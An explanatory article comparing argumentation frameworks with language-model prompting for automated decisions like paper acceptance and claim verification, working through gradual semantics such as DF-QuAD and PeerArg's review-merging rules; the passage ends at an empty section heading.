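# Argumentation frameworks compared with black-box language models for automated decisions: transparency and accuracy

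## What is being compared, and what would make a decision transparent?

An argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges record which arguments attack or support which. A computer can apply a fixed formula to this graph to calculate how well a conclusion holds up against opposing arguments. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage, and it can answer the same question without a graph. Engineers call it a black box because a reader cannot check its verdict by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. The two approaches are used, sometimes as alternatives but more often together, to predict whether a conference will accept a paper, whether a factual claim is true, who won a debate or which treatment suits a patient.

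### One decision, made two ways

*PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) tested both approaches on the task of predicting from a scientific paper's reviews whether the venue accepted it. The first approach used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples into a model's input without retraining it. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, a prompt containing the reviews and outcomes of four other papers, two accepted and two rejected, followed by the new paper's reviews. The prompt ended with the word "Decision", and the model completed it with a one-word prediction, accept or reject.

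The second approach turns each review into a graph with three layers. The review's sentences are at the bottom, seven aspects of quality are in the middle (appropriateness, clarity, novelty, soundness, comparison with earlier work, substance and impact), and the decision is at the top. For example, a sentence complaining that a section is incomprehensible attacks clarity. Every argument has a number between 0 and 1, and the formula passes these numbers upward to produce a number for the decision. In a worked example, the decision gets 0.61, 0.53 and 0.85 from the three reviews. All three exceed 0.5, so a simple majority vote returns accept. A reader can also look at the middle layer, where the second review has 0.1 for soundness, 0.2 for clarity and 0.8 for comparison with earlier work.

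The graph still depends on the language model. Mistral-7B also sorts the sentences into aspects, this time using ten solved examples, and a second neural network, trained on Twitter posts, labels each sentence positive or negative. A reader can inspect the resulting graph but not how the models sorted the sentences.

### The terms

An argument can be a sentence from a review, a passage from a webpage or a few lines written by a language model. An argument attacks the arguments it counts against and supports the ones it counts in favour of. The claim is the argument at the root of the graph and stands for the decision, such as "this paper should be accepted".

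Two numbers belong to each argument. The base score is its strength before anyone counts its attackers and supporters. The strength is the value it has afterwards. The formula that leads from the first to the second is a gradual semantics, and there are several to choose from. A graph with attacks, supports and base scores is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. In the notation of Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, it has four parts, ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩:

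- A is the set of arguments.
- R⁻ and R⁺ are the attacks and the supports, as ordered pairs of arguments. No pair belongs to both.
- τ assigns each argument a base score in [0, 1].

A gradual semantics is then a function σ that assigns each argument a strength in [0, 1].

The claim also has a base score, or starting score, which system builders either set to a neutral 0.5 or get directly from a language model. A threshold then turns the claim's strength into a verdict, usually "true" or "accept" if the strength is above 0.5. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the task and did not tune it. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that has two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for any strength between them.

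The 2024 work on argumentative language models also illustrates the alternatives to a graph, using the model Mixtral and the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Mixtral judges the claim false when it answers directly, and also when it first writes out its reasoning, a method known as chain-of-thought. In the third method, which Freedman and colleagues named ArgLLM, Mixtral writes one argument for the claim and one against, with scores of 0.85 and 0.70. The formula then gives the claim a strength of 0.75, so the verdict is "true".

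### From attacks alone to numbers

The original frameworks had no scores or supports. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which others. Whether an argument is accepted depends only on its place in this graph of attacks, not on its content.

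Dung's opening example is a dispute between representatives of two countries at war. The first says that talks are impossible because the other government does not recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the other government terrorist. The first two arguments attack each other, and the third attacks the second. Nothing attacks the third, so it is accepted. It defeats the second, so the first is accepted too. Dung calls a set of arguments admissible if no member attacks another member and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. This rule does not test whether the arguments are true. It formalises the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

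Sometimes the graph does not determine which arguments to accept. Dung gives the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was a Republican (so presumably not a pacifist) and a Quaker (so presumably a pacifist). The two arguments attack each other, so one can accept either of them, though a cautious reasoner accepts neither.

In such a framework, an argument can help another only by attacking its attacker. Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, added support as an independent relation, which makes the framework bipolar. In one of their examples, a newsroom is deciding whether to publish a story. The argument for publishing is that the story is important, and this is supported by the fact that it concerns public health. The argument against is that the person involved is private and has not agreed to publication. This objection is attacked by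 the argument that she is a minister, which is attacked by the argument that she has resigned, which is attacked in turn by the argument that the head of government refused her resignation. Amgoud and colleagues also proposed an early formula that scores arguments in such graphs from −1 to 1, and the case for publishing scores 1/15, just above zero. They noted a drawback that later formulas share, which is that an argument with evenly matched reasons on both sides gets the same score as an argument with none.

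The use of argumentation frameworks for decision support came from engineering design. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) uses graphs that design teams draw to record their options and the reasons for and against each. One graph covers whether a building management system or the occupants should control a room's ventilation. Two arguments favour the management system, one because it saves energy and the other because elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack the second, including that the building's target market is young professionals. Occupant control has one argument for it (user satisfaction) and one against it (negligence can lead to losses). With every base score at 0.5, an older algorithm called QuAD gives the management system a strength of about 0.766 and occupant control 0.5.

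In QuAD, an option with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could then raise it abruptly to a comparatively high value, which is a flaw for some uses. Rago and colleagues introduced DF-QuAD, the "discontinuity-free" version, to remove these jumps, and most of the experiments on language models use it. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2019), in *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation*, later showed that many of the properties researchers had required of such formulas follow from two principles, balance and monotonicity. Roughly, balance requires that an argument's strength move away from its base score only towards the side with the stronger arguments, and monotonicity requires that strengthening an attacker never raise the argument's strength and strengthening a supporter never lower it.

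### Three designs

The ventilation graph is a framework that people built by hand, which is the oldest and most laborious of the three designs. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited practical use of argumentation to its need for structured inputs, such as hand-crafted knowledge bases and rules for each domain. Language models remove much of that labour because they can read and write ordinary text. In the second design, a hybrid, a language model supplies the arguments, the scores or both, and a formula evaluates them. The third design uses a language model alone, with direct, few-shot or chain-of-thought prompting.

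Hybrids vary considerably. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide their process into four stages: constructing the arguments, assessing them, applying the formal semantics and making the decision. A language model may be used in any stage except the third. The table compares some of these systems with a hand-built graph and a language model alone.

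| System | Source of the arguments | Source of the scores | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation graph | Design engineers | 0.5 throughout | Formula |
| PeerArg | Reviewers' sentences, which a language model sorts | 0.5, or a sentiment model | Formula, in some variants with a vote |
| ArgLLM | Language model | Language model | Formula |
| ArgRAG | Retrieved passages | 0.5 throughout | Formula |
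| ArgCheck | Retrieved evidence | No scores; priorities between sources | Language model, after a formal test of the evidence |
| Few-shot or direct answer | None | None | Language model |

In some argumentation methods, a language model makes the final decision instead of the formal semantics. In ArgCheck, a fact-checking method, the semantics identifies which pieces of evidence survive the attacks on them, and a language model then writes the verdict. Qlt-Arg, one of the two methods that Han and colleagues propose, works similarly, but its final model receives all the evidence, including the pieces that did not survive. Explaining why such a system reached its verdict therefore still requires explaining the output of a black-box model.

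Nearly all the recent evidence concerns hybrids, which limits what an accuracy comparison can show. If an ArgLLM does worse than a direct answer from the same language model, the cause may be the formula, the arguments or the scores, and we can infer little from the result about a graph that experts in the field have written themselves.

### Four meanings of transparency

People who call argumentation frameworks transparent can mean at least four things, and a system may have one of them without the others.

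**Seeing the reasons.** A few-shot model that returns one word shows the reader no reasons. An argumentation graph does show reasons, and so does chain-of-thought, at least on its face. The two can still differ in whether the reasons shown produced the verdict. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision, rather than merely sounding plausible. A later section covers the evidence on whether chain-of-thought is faithful.

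Anyone who has the graph, the base scores and the formula can repeat the calculation and must get the same strength. In this sense, Freedman and colleagues call the verdicts of their 2026 system faithful "by construction" to the arguments and scores. This guarantee does not cover how the graph is produced from the claim. In the ArgLLM experiments, the language models wrote their arguments at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output, so a second run on the same claim could produce different arguments, scores and possibly a different verdict.

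**Knowing where the inputs came from.** Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument to be linked to the passage of text behind it, so that readers can catch invented or unsupported arguments. These links do not explain the arguments' scores. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system that uses a QBAF to review AI-generated descriptions of an organisation's data. In its reference version, the agent that writes an argument also assigns its base score. The paper states that the strengths are "not calibrated probabilities" and that the base scores in its worked example do not come from a rubric or rating study. Its formula also gives any argument without attackers or supporters a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score, so a 0.73 that looks like a lukewarm endorsement is the highest strength such an argument can have.

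**Contestability** means that a person can change an argument or a score and the decision responds in a predictable direction. In an example from Vasileiou and colleagues, a system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the solver recalculates the graph, which may reverse the recommendation. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where users can see the graph behind a verdict and contest mistakes in it. Such a correction applies to one case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) introduces ArgEval, which builds a general framework for each treatment option in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, so that one change to the shared framework can carry over to later patients.

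### How the experiments count correct decisions

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the share correct within each class, averaged over the classes, so accepted papers as a group count as much as rejected ones even when there are fewer of them. Macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For the "accept" class, precision is the share of papers marked "accept" that were really accepted, and recall is the share of accepted papers that the system marked "accept".

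Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro F1 can differ widely. If a conference accepts 20 of 100 papers, a program that rejects all 100 has an accuracy of 80%, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of about 0.44. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on a test set with equal numbers of each class, such as the ArgLLM sets with 250 true and 250 false claims.

Two formulas go by the name macro F1. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends averaging the per-class F1 scores and warns that the other formula can score a heavily biased classifier too highly and even change which system ranks first. PeerArg's charts are labelled macro F1, but the captions list the proportion of papers predicted correctly, which is accuracy.

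A gap in percentage points is one percentage minus another. Han and colleagues report 78.41% for one of their methods on debates and 74.38% for a direct answer. The gap is 4.03 percentage points, and the first figure is about 5.4% larger than the second.

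## How do weighted arguments become a decision?

A gradual semantics usually calculates an argument's strength in two steps. Aggregation combines the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters into a single number, and influence then uses that number to raise or lower the argument's base score. DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and MLP-based semantics all follow this pattern, but they carry out the steps differently enough that choosing one over another can reverse a decision.

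Sukpanichnant and colleagues illustrate DF-QuAD and MLP-based semantics on a QBAF with four arguments. In the notation ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, it consists of:

- A = {a, b, c, d}
- R⁻ = {(b, c), (c, d)}, so b attacks c and c attacks d
- R⁺ = {(a, c)}, so a supports c
- τ(a) = 0.5, τ(b) = 0.4, τ(c) = 0.2 and τ(d) = 0.7

The claim is d. No argument attacks or supports a or b, so their strengths equal their base scores under all three formulas. The strength of c is calculated next, then that of d. Because c attacks d, anything that strengthens c weakens d. Argument a supports c, so it counts against d even though no edge joins them.

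### DF-QuAD

DF-QuAD combines the supporters and the attackers separately. Two strengths x and y combine to x + y − xy, so two supporters at 0.5 give a combined support of 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875. Each new argument closes part of the remaining gap to 1. In general:

- combined support: u = 1 − ∏(1 − σ(s)), multiplying over all supporters s
- combined attack: v = 1 − ∏(1 − σ(r)), multiplying over all attackers r
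- aggregate: g = u − v

Without supporters u is 0, and without attackers v is 0. The aggregate always lies between −1 and 1. The influence step for an argument x is then:

- σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · g, if g is 0 or more
- σ(x) = τ(x) + τ(x) · g, if g is negative

In words, an aggregate of 0.3 moves the argument 30% of the way from its base score to 1, and an aggregate of −0.3 moves it 30% of the way to 0. On the example graph:

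- For c, u = 0.5 and v = 0.4, so g = 0.1 and σ(c) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.
- For d, u = 0 and v = 0.28, so g = −0.28 and σ(d) = 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.504.

### Quadratic energy

Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains a formula that simply adds up the strengths on each side. The aggregate, or energy, is the supporters' total minus the attackers' total:

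- E = Σσ(s) − Σσ(r)

This number has no upper or lower limit, so the influence step has to squeeze it into the scale. It uses h(z) = z² / (1 + z²):

- σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · h(E), if E is 0 or more
- σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x) · h(−E), if E is negative

As in DF-QuAD, the result is a share of the distance to 1 or 0, but the share is no longer proportional to the aggregate. An energy of 0.1 moves the argument 1% of the way, an energy of 1 moves it half the way and an energy of 3 moves it 90% of the way. A small surplus on one side therefore has almost no effect. On the example graph:

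- For c, E = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and h(0.1) = 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099, so σ(c) ≈ 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.208.
- For d, E ≈ −0.208 and h(0.208) ≈ 0.0432 / 1.0432 ≈ 0.0414, so σ(d) ≈ 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.0414 ≈ 0.671.

### MLP-based semantics

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and often puts the total through a curve that returns a value between 0 and 1. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, turned this procedure into a gradual semantics. The aggregate is the same E as in quadratic energy, and the influence step is:

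- σ(x) = φ(ln(τ(x) / (1 − τ(x))) + E), where φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. A base score of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The formula multiplies the odds by e^E and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. On the example graph:

- For c, the odds are 0.25 and E = 0.1. The new odds are 0.25 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.276, so σ(c) ≈ 0.276 / 1.276 ≈ 0.216.
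- For d, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.333 and E ≈ −0.216. The new odds are 2.333 × e^(−0.216) ≈ 1.879, so σ(d) ≈ 1.879 / 2.879 ≈ 0.653.

Under this formula, a QBAF without cycles is a small neural network, so engineers can learn its base scores from data as they would train other networks. The equivalence does little to make ordinary networks more transparent. Potyka points out that they remain difficult to understand because they are large and dense. The example graph is readable mainly because it has only four nodes and each stands for an argument, not because of the arithmetic.

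### Saturation and disagreement

All three formulas leave d above 0.5, so with the usual threshold the verdict is "true" in each case. The margin is small under DF-QuAD. If the base score of b drops from 0.4 to 0.35, c gains strength and d falls to 0.476, which reverses the verdict. With the same change, d is still 0.668 under quadratic energy and 0.651 under MLP-based semantics.

The gap grows when there are many arguments. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has five supporters and ten attackers, each with a strength of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the combined support is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.969 and the combined attack is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999. The aggregate is about −0.030, so the claim ends at about 0.485. The attackers' two-to-one majority hardly affects the result because both combined values are already close to the maximum of 1. Because of this effect, called saturation, even a thousand more attackers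 could not take the claim below 0.484.

The quadratic energy model does not cap the totals in this way. Its energy is total support minus total attack, or 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. Since h(2.5) = 6.25 / 7.25 ≈ 0.862, the claim's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.862 ≈ 0.07.

The table also includes some smaller cases, in which the arguments for and against the claim have no attackers or supporters of their own.

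| Claim and its arguments | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | MLP-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 0.5; five supporters and ten attackers at 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.069 | 0.076 |
| Claim 0.5; one supporter at 0.9, two attackers at 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.495 | 0.475 |
| Claim 0.5; supporters at 0.1 and 0.2, one attacker at 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Claim 1; one attacker at 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the verdict depends on the formula. Two attackers at 0.5 combine to 0.75 under DF-QuAD, which is less than the supporter's 0.9, but they add up to 1 under the other two formulas. Whoever chooses the formula therefore judges in advance, for every case, whether one strong reason outweighs two middling ones.

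The third row is an example from *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), in which the claim is that AI's effect on employment remains uncertain. The paper prints 0.62 for MLP-based semantics and cites this as a case where formulas give opposite results. However, the MLP-based formula gives 0.35, which is below 0.5, as are the other results.

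These questions matter in practice because language models can easily produce many arguments, some of them near-copies. The three formulas don't check for similarity, so they count five paraphrases of one reason as five reasons. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), who built *ARGORA*, a system in which several language models debate a question, found that repeated arguments often cause saturation. ARGORA therefore compares the meaning of each new argument with those already in the graph and drops it if it is too similar.

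Many weak arguments can also have a large combined effect. In *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, Potyka and Booth argue that a film's acting should not be judged great just because many reviewers call it "okay". They propose limiting how far an argument's strength can move, based on its strongest attacker or supporter. They say DF-QuAD has such a limit, but its formula does not enforce one. Two hundred supporters with a strength of 0.01 each raise a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.93 under DF-QuAD, 0.90 under quadratic energy and 0.88 under MLP-based semantics. One of their proposed replacements uses a weighted average of the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, which raises the claim only to 0.505. With five supporters against ten attackers, it gives about 0.42.

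### The order of calculation, and cycles

In a graph without cycles, the calculation starts from the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the claim. Each argument needs only one calculation, because the strengths of its attackers and supporters are already final. Potyka (2018) proved in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* that the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. This applies to trees of arguments and counterarguments, such as those in the ArgLLM method, because they have no cycles.

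Two arguments that attack each other, such as "buy the shares" and "sell the shares", form a cycle. Each one's strength depends on the other's, so neither can be calculated first. The usual remedy is to start every argument at its base score, then repeatedly recalculate all the strengths at the same time until they stop changing.

The arguments' strengths may never converge, however many times they are updated. In an example from the same paper, one argument has a base score of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of the first goes from 0.9 to 0.18, then 0.96, 0.06 and 0.99, and it continues to alternate between values that get closer to 0 and 1. Quadratic energy also fails to converge on this graph. In such cases the strengths are undefined and the system cannot return a decision.

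For MLP-based semantics, Potyka proved that iteration always converges if the largest edge weight times the largest number of edges into any argument is less than 4. If all weights are 1, each argument can have up to three attackers and supporters combined. This bound is close to the best possible, since iteration never converges on one graph with a product of 4.02. Some other semantics converge on every graph but have drawbacks. One of them uses only the strongest attacker and supporter of each argument, and no argument's final score can differ from its base score by more than 0.25.

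Another option is to move each strength only part of the way towards its recalculated value. With a step of one half, the two arguments in the example settle at about 0.64 and 0.36. Shrinking the steps towards zero gives a continuous version of the semantics, which matches the ordinary one on graphs without cycles. Potyka and Booth knew of no graph on which the continuous version fails to settle, but they had no proof that it always does. Han and colleagues use continuous quadratic energy for graphs of retrieved evidence, and stop once no strength is changing at a rate above 0.001.

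### Edge weights

An argument can be true and still have little bearing on the claim. A base score alone cannot represent this, so some frameworks also give each edge a weight. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) define weights between 0 and 1 that multiply an argument's strength before aggregation. In their example of a film recommender, the base scores could come from reviews and the weights from a viewer's preferences, such as how much the acting matters to them.

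If the attack from c on d in the worked graph has a weight of 0.5, DF-QuAD counts c as 0.14 instead of 0.28. The strength of d then rises from 0.504 to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.602. With the same weight, d has a strength of about 0.693 under quadratic energy and about 0.677 under MLP-based semantics. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge, and a weight of 1 on every edge restores the original formulas.

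Han and colleagues tested Qnt-Arg, their method for debates, with and without weights. The unweighted version uses a single base score for both whether an argument is valid and whether it really supports or attacks its target. The weighted version uses a separate number for each, so a reader can tell a doubtful argument from an irrelevant one.

### What should a formula guarantee?

Potyka compared DF-QuAD, quadratic energy, MLP-based semantics and the Euler-based semantics, an older formula that also adds up strengths, on 14 properties from the literature. Several are hard to dispute, and all four formulas have them. Renaming the arguments must not change their strengths, and neither must adding an unconnected graph. An argument without attackers or supporters must keep its base score. (The data-governance formula described earlier breaks this last rule.)

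Another such property is monotonicity, which means that strengthening an attacker never raises an argument's score and strengthening a supporter never lowers it. Yin and colleagues proved that all three formulas satisfy it on graphs without cycles. They also extended the result to edge weights, which matters for contestability, as a later section explains. A stricter version requires every such change to have some effect. DF-QuAD fails this version when an argument has an attacker and a supporter that are both at full strength, because the argument then stays at its base score regardless of its other attackers and supporters.

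The monotonicity result applies only when a single path connects the argument to its target. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) gives a DF-QuAD example in which an argument e supports one argument for the claim and two against it. With e at 0.5, the claim has a strength of about 0.37. Deleting e raises the claim's strength to 0.5, which suggests that e weakens the claim, but making e stronger also raises the claim's strength.

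Other properties are closer to matters of taste:

- Duality requires attacks and supports to have mirror-image effects. The Euler-based semantics lacks it. In one of Potyka's examples, the same set of arguments lowers a neutral claim to 0.39 when it attacks and raises it to 0.65 when it supports. A court that puts the burden of proof on one side might want some asymmetry, though a starting score below 0.5 is a simpler way to get it.
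- Open-mindedness requires that enough strong arguments can overturn any starting score. DF-QuAD lacks it, since a neutral claim with a single supporter at 0.5 can never fall below 0.25. Quadratic energy has it. MLP-based semantics has it except at base scores of exactly 0 and 1, which no argument can change.
- Cancellation requires an attacker and a supporter of equal strength to have no net effect. All four formulas have this property, and Alfano and colleagues object to its consequences.

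The objection concerns a claim with a base score of 1 and two attackers at full strength. Quadratic energy gives this claim a strength of 0.2. Adding five more attackers and five supporters, all at full strength, leaves it at 0.2, although the sides are now nearly even at seven to five. Alfano and colleagues think the claim's strength should rise, and one of their new formulas gives 0.9. The two answers differ on whether the size of a majority or its proportion should count, and neither is a mathematical error.

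Extreme base scores matter in hybrids because a language model may well report complete confidence. In the last row of the table, both the claim and its only attacker have a score of 1. The attacker then has no effect under MLP-based semantics, the claim's own score has no effect under DF-QuAD, and quadratic energy gives a result halfway between the two. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) found the same contrast between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy across the range of scores when an argument has a single attacker or supporter. The attacker's or supporter's score dominates the outcome under DF-QuAD, but under quadratic energy it matters about as much as the target's own base score.

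### The threshold, and what a strength means

Han and colleagues return "true" at 0.5 or above, so a claim that starts at 0.5 and has no arguments at all would count as true. (Rules without numbers, such as the grounded semantics covered later, need no threshold because they accept or reject arguments directly.)

For a claim with a neutral starting score, a strength above 0.5 means that its supporters outweigh its attackers under the chosen formula. *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2016) argues for 0.5 as the neutral value on a scale from 0 to 1. With any other starting score, comparing the strength with 0.5 doesn't reliably show which side is stronger. In the worked graph, d has one attacker and no supporters, but it still passes the threshold under all three formulas because it started at 0.7. To see whether the arguments raised or lowered a claim's strength, a reader has to compare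 that strength with the starting score.

A strength at or near 0.5 can have several causes. The claim may have started at 0.5 and met either no arguments or evenly matched ones, or it may have started higher and been weakened by attacking arguments. Under DF-QuAD, saturation can also return a claim to almost 0.5 when there is plenty of evidence, even if that evidence favors one side. A strength of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the claim has an even chance of being true.

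The base scores given to arguments are rarely probabilities. Kampik and colleagues note that a base score can express either an argument's credibility or its importance. Potyka suggests using an expert's track record, which gives the score a clear meaning. An expert with five correct and two incorrect assessments would get 5/7, or about 0.71. But *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation* (2021) found no standard way to derive base scores from an argument's premises and inference rules, and *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) still describes the choice of initial strengths for real debates as underexplored.

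Even if the inputs were probabilities, the outputs would not follow the rules of probability. For example, the strengths that Rago and colleagues report for the two rival ventilation options add up to more than 1. Influence also runs only from an argument to its target, but as Potyka explains, probabilities usually work in both directions, so learning that a conclusion is false also lowers confidence in the evidence for it.

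Researchers who want probabilities need more than the strengths a QBAF produces. One option is a probabilistic argumentation framework, which covers every graph that could result from leaving out uncertain arguments and adds up the probabilities of those in which the claim is acceptable. The number of graphs can grow exponentially, which makes the calculation far harder than a single pass through a QBAF. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) instead adds a separate probabilistic layer to a gradual semantics. Jin and colleagues divide each answer's strength by the total for all the answers, so the results add up to 1 but are not necessarily accurate as probabilities. Checking accuracy requires comparing strengths with known outcomes, for example to see whether about 80% of the claims with a strength of 0.8 are true.

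## How are several reviews combined, and can the combined decision be explained?

A gradual semantics gives one strength for one graph, but a paper usually has several reviewers. Sukpanichnant and colleagues therefore designed PeerArg to build a separate graph for each review and then merge the results. Different merging rules can produce different verdicts on the same reviews.

### From a review to a graph

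PeerArg processes each review in four steps:

1. Mistral-7B assigns every sentence to one or more of the seven aspects, or to "other" if none of them fits.
2. The sentiment model labels the sentence. A positive sentence supports its aspects and a negative one attacks them.
3. Each sentence gets a base score, which is either 0.5 or the sentiment model's own score. The aspects start at 0.5, unless the reviewers also rated each aspect and the system uses those ratings.
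4. DF-QuAD or MLP-based semantics calculates the strength of each aspect and then that of the decision.

Suppose two sentences praise a paper's clarity and one criticises it, all with a base score of 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the combined support is 0.75 and the combined attack is 0.5, so the score for clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

This number measures how good the paper is on clarity, not how much clarity should count in the decision. If PeerArg passed aspect strengths on unchanged, a soundness of 0.1 would produce only a weak attack, and a worse flaw would produce an even weaker one. PeerArg therefore converts each strength s into a weight of 2|s − 0.5|. An aspect below 0.5 attacks the decision with this weight, and any other aspect supports it. Clarity at 0.625 becomes a support of 0.25, soundness at 0.1 becomes an attack of 0.8, and an aspect at exactly 0.5 has no effect.

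Even this stage loses some information. The sentiment model gives each sentence a single label, so "the idea is new but the writing is poor" counts as praise for both novelty and clarity or as criticism of both. The model's score estimates how likely the label is to be right, not how serious the criticism is, so a trivial complaint stated bluntly could get a higher base score than a major one stated politely. Sentences in the "other" category do not affect the decision. A reviewer's concern about research ethics could easily end up there, because none of the seven aspects covers ethics.

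### Averaging the reviews into one graph

Before merging the reviews, PeerArg deletes the sentences from each graph, which leaves the seven aspects and the decision. Each of these eight arguments then has one strength per reviewer. PeerArg can average each argument's strengths and build a new graph from the averages. It applies the same conversion to the averaged aspects and uses the decision's average as the decision's starting score.

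The table shows this for the three-reviewer example, whose decision strengths of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.85 appeared earlier.

| Argument | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average | Role in the merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.67 | Supports with 0.33 |
| Clarity | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.57 | Supports with 0.13 |
| Novelty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | Attacks with 0.20 |
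| Soundness | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.47 | Attacks with 0.07 |
| Comparison | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | Attacks with 0.20 |
| Substance | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Supports with 0.40 |
| Impact | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.67 | Supports with 0.33 |
| Decision | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 | Starting score of 0.66 |

Under DF-QuAD, the four supporters combine to about 0.769 and the three attackers to about 0.403. The aggregate is 0.366, so the decision moves 36.6% of the way from 0.663 to 1 and ends at about 0.79. MLP-based semantics gives about 0.80. Both are above 0.5, so PeerArg predicts that the venue accepted the paper.

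### Voting on the reviewers' decisions

PeerArg can also leave the aspects aside and let the reviewers' decision strengths vote. In the binary version, a strength above 0.5 is a vote to accept and anything else is a vote to reject. In the five-level version, PeerArg divides the scale into equal bands:

- below 0.2: strong reject (−2)
- 0.2 to 0.4: weak reject (−1)
- 0.4 to 0.6: borderline (0)
- 0.6 to 0.8: weak accept (+1)
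- 0.8 and above: strong accept (+2)

Each version can use either a majority rule or an all-accept rule. Under binary majority, a paper is accepted only if more reviewers vote to accept than to reject. Under five-level majority, it is accepted only if the votes total more than zero. Under the all-accept rule, every reviewer has to vote to accept, and a borderline vote is not enough.

In the example, the votes are weak accept, borderline and strong accept. They add up to +3, so five-level majority accepts the paper. Binary majority and binary all-accept also accept it. Five-level all-accept rejects it because Reviewer 2's strength of 0.53 is only borderline.

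The two majority rules can also disagree. If the strengths were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, binary majority would accept by two votes to one. Five-level majority would reject, because the two borderline votes carry no weight and the third is a strong reject. Choosing between the rules is an editorial policy decision about whether one emphatic reviewer should be able to overrule two lukewarm ones. The pipeline has 24 variants, given two ways to set the sentences' base scores, two formulas for the review graphs and six merging rules (the four votes, plus averaging followed by either formula).

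### The example's numbers do not fit together

The three decision strengths in the example do not follow from the aspect strengths beside them. Reviewer 2's soundness, clarity and novelty attack the decision with strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Only comparison supports it, with 0.6, and the other three aspects are at 0.5, so they have no effect. DF-QuAD with a neutral starting score gives a decision strength of 0.33, which is a rejection, but the example has 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.65 for Reviewer 1 and 0.58 for Reviewer 3. No single starting score produces all three printed values under either DF-QuAD or MLP-based semantics, so they are probably just illustrative.

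The merging rules agree much less on the recalculated strengths.

| Merging rule | Printed: 0.61, 0.53, 0.85 | Recalculated: 0.65, 0.33, 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then DF-QuAD | Accept (0.79) | Accept (0.70) |
| Averaging, then MLP-based | Accept (0.80) | Accept (0.69) |
| Binary majority | Accept (3 to 0) | Accept (2 to 1) |
| Binary all-accept | Accept | Reject |
| Five-level majority | Accept (+3) | Reject (0) |
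| Five-level all-accept | Reject | Reject |

With the recalculated strengths, three rules accept the paper and three reject it. Five-level majority, which belongs to the variant that did best overall in the experiments, reverses its decision. This is partly due to Reviewer 3, whose review is enthusiastic on five of the seven aspects. But because of saturation, the five supporters combine to 0.998 and the two attackers to 0.84, so the decision reaches only 0.58 and the vote is borderline.

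### What merging hides

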